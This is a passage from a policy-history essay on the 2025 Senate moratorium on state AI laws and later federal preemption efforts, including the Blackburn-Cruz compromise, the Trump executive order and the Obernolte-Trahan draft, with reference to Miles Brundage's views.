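Weil expected the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, to reject the provision, but she approved it on 21 June, according to Obsolete, and reopened her decision a few days later. The wording then might have let the Commerce Department withhold existing BEAD funds even from states that wanted no new money. MacDonough decided that the moratorium could stay only if the condition applied to $500 million in new broadband funding and not to the $42.45 billion Congress had already appropriated, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58*.

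BEAD has 56 recipients, counting the states, the District of Columbia and the territories. An equal share would be about $758 million of the older fund and about $8.9 million of the new money. Under the earlier wording, a state that kept enforcing its AI laws might have lost the larger sum. After the change, it could keep enforcing them by turning down the smaller one. The Center for AI Safety thought some states might have done so, which seems likely given how little money they would have given up.

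Accepting the money would have been riskier. Obsolete read the revised text to mean that a state taking any of the new funding also put its share of the older fund at risk. On that reading, the average state would have risked $758 million to gain about $9 million. Neither Cruz's committee factsheet nor the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, mentioned this risk when explaining the offer.

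States varied widely around these averages. Montana and New York were due similar total amounts from BEAD, but Montana's came to 22% of its state budget and New York's to 0.3%. Weil also pointed out that in many states a governor could accept the deal alone and bind the state for years after leaving office. So the late June version might have restrained mainly smaller, rural states that were passing few AI laws anyway. New York and California, whose rules the supporters most wanted to stop, could have refused the money with little effect on their budgets.

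### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn objected partly because Tennessee's ELVIS Act was among the laws at risk. She had privately offered Cruz a much weaker moratorium, according to Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025). It would have lasted two years and exempted all existing state AI laws, along with civil torts and laws on children's online safety.

The deal Blackburn reached with Cruz on Sunday 29 June gave her less. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and added exemptions for laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, likeness, voice or image. Politico reported that Blackburn accepted it partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act, a separate bill. The R Street Institute, Thierer's employer, welcomed the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise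 Offers a Path Forward*.

That night, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, argued in *The AI Moratorium* that the exemptions would probably fail. The new text listed the protected kinds of law as examples of "generally applicable" laws, but exempted them only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act targets AI almost exclusively, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects, so its burden on AI is probably disproportionate. If so, the exemption written for Blackburn would not have covered the law she most wanted to protect.

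Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that the condition applied only to the last item in the list, the common law, as a defender of the text could argue. A comma separated the condition from the list, which suggests that it qualified every item. The common law is also general and unlikely to burden AI in particular, so there would be little reason to attach such a condition to it alone, and a statute like the ELVIS Act is a much more natural target.

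The defender can also argue that courts try not to read a statute in a way that leaves some of its words without effect, so a judge might hesitate to rule that an exemption for likeness laws did not cover the law that inspired it. But a state would have had to win that argument in court. Arnold and Bullock expected that any company facing enforcement could sue to stop it, so even a law eventually found exempt could have spent years in litigation.

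The compromise was in one respect harsher than the earlier Senate draft, which had exempted generally applicable laws without the burden test. Under the new wording, statutes on data protection or facial recognition might have lost that exemption. None of the new exemptions covered frontier safety laws such as the RAISE Act, so the deal did nothing to protect the outside checks that Brundage wanted.

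### The reversal and the vote

On Monday 30 June, advocacy groups took the LawAI analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative activist Mike Davis also began calling Blackburn's office, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, by Shakeel Hashim. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had already filed an amendment to strike the whole provision. Her office collected criticism of the deal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, including a statement from more than 130 organizations that the changes endangered the laws they were supposed to protect.

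Blackburn abandoned the deal late that night. She, Cantwell and the Maine Republican Susan Collins sponsored the amendment that the Senate adopted at around 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The vote was 99 to 1, and Cruz voted in favor.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment. In *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, Loesel (2025) described him as standing alone in support of the moratorium. But Mowshowitz wrote that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle. If so, his vote shows little about his view of state AI laws.

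### Why the moratorium lost

Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, argued that the margin greatly overstated the opposition. In his account, Blackburn's reversal threw Senate Republicans into disorder, and their leaders arranged a show of unity on the amendment before the vote on the whole bill. He called the result a close win for the moratorium's opponents. Chilson had a motive to make the defeat look small, but Mowshowitz, who was on the other side, found his account credible.

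The names on record also suggest that the contest was close. Obsolete calculated that four Republicans could remove the provision if every Democrat joined them. Blackburn and Collins sponsored the final amendment, and Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter from Blackburn asking John Thune, the majority leader, to remove the moratorium. That makes four Republicans, but signing the letter did not guarantee a vote, and advocates feared that Thune could restore the provision in a later party-line amendment. The opponents may therefore have had just enough votes, which weakens Loesel's inference that a standalone moratorium would have no chance of passing.

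Even if the moratorium had passed the Senate, it might have failed in the House. The House had passed HR 1 by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would oppose the bill if it returned with the moratorium. Van Beek told Obsolete that Greene would have faced "unbelievable pressure" to give way.

The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments as the Republican dissenters' concerns. Hashim calls the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. His best evidence is that Blackburn accepted the deal when she thought it protected children and performers, then dropped it when she learned that it might not. He bets that a moratorium covering only laws aimed at extreme risks, like SB 1047, would have passed.

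Mowshowitz reached a similar view. He thought Republicans opposed the moratorium because they feared large technology companies and had specific worries such as child safety and copyright. He also thought hardly anyone spoke publicly about catastrophic risk, though he allowed that concern about it may have mattered in the background.

Hashim's bet is less certain than his account of Blackburn. She was only one of the senators needed, and a Republican who objected on states' rights grounds could have objected to a narrower ban too. But there is little evidence that Brundage's main concerns, such as biological attacks and company safety claims that outsiders cannot check, decided the vote.

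No known account credits Brundage with influencing the result. Hashim gives much of the credit for Blackburn's change of mind to coalition-building by LawAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the advocacy group Encode, and does not mention Brundage. No public reaction by Brundage to the vote is known.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters began planning another attempt within days. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he would look for another route to preemption. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that by 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly backed the idea the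 next day. A week later, the sponsors had still not published a text, as Bullock (2025) noted in Lawfare.

In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blames the defeat on another request for preemption without a meaningful federal standard, which reunited child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the Republican party, AI safety advocates and the left. This explanation fits both defeats. It also fits a shift on the industry side. The head of a group financed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had begun to endorse a broader federal framework than the industry would have accepted six months earlier.

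Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order set a policy of light national regulation but did not itself preempt or invalidate any state law, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*. It required the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. Commerce also had to set the conditions under which states could remain eligible for BEAD broadband funding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. The administration was returning to the broadband money five months after the Senate had dropped that approach.

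The task force's first success came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over its AI Act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement that same day and that the court blocked it three days later. Because Colorado had already agreed to the pause, the case is weak evidence of how courts would treat a state that defended its law.

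No response by Brundage to the defense bill push or the executive order is known.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would replace them with federal duties. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to third-party audits. Companies that failed to comply would face civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also bar developers from retaliating against whistleblowers.

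The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models, would run the scheme. According to LawAI, the draft would move the center out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and authorize $100 million a year for it. Private firms known as independent verification organizations would carry out the audits under the center's supervision.

Much of this is close to what Brundage had asked for a year earlier. His June 2025 essay called for federal fines, outside assessment and whistleblower protection. He also suggested that safety standards could be kept up to date by private bodies or by a "regulatory market", in which private regulators compete under government oversight. In March 2025 he had published a dialogue with Dean Ball about Ball's proposal for private governance. Given these similarities, he would plausibly have welcomed the draft's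 audit rules, but no statement of his on the draft is known, so it is unclear whether he thought the rules strong enough or worth three years of preemption.

Critics disagree about how much authority the states would lose. The main clause covers state rules "specifically regulating the development of" AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock called the preemption sweeping, while an essay replying to him, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, calls it extremely narrow. The answer depends largely on what counts as development. A rule on how employers use hiring software would seem to survive, but the frontier laws of New York, California and Illinois seem at risk because they regulate how companies build and test models. A rule requiring chatbots to protect children is harder to classify, because a company may have to change the model to comply.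 Even on a broad reading, the clause covers much less than the House moratorium, which also applied to the use of AI.

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states still asked Congress to reject it, MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. Their bipartisan letter warned of harm to children, workers and communities. Offering federal rules in return won a Democratic cosponsor, which the 2025 moratorium never had in the House, but it did not end the states' opposition.

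### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a moratorium nor a federal framework. The three state frontier laws remained on the books.

The dispute over what the executive branch can do alone continues. EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed every federal preemption move since the December 2025 order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order alone cannot do this, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because an agency's rules can override state law if Congress has authorized the agency to make them.
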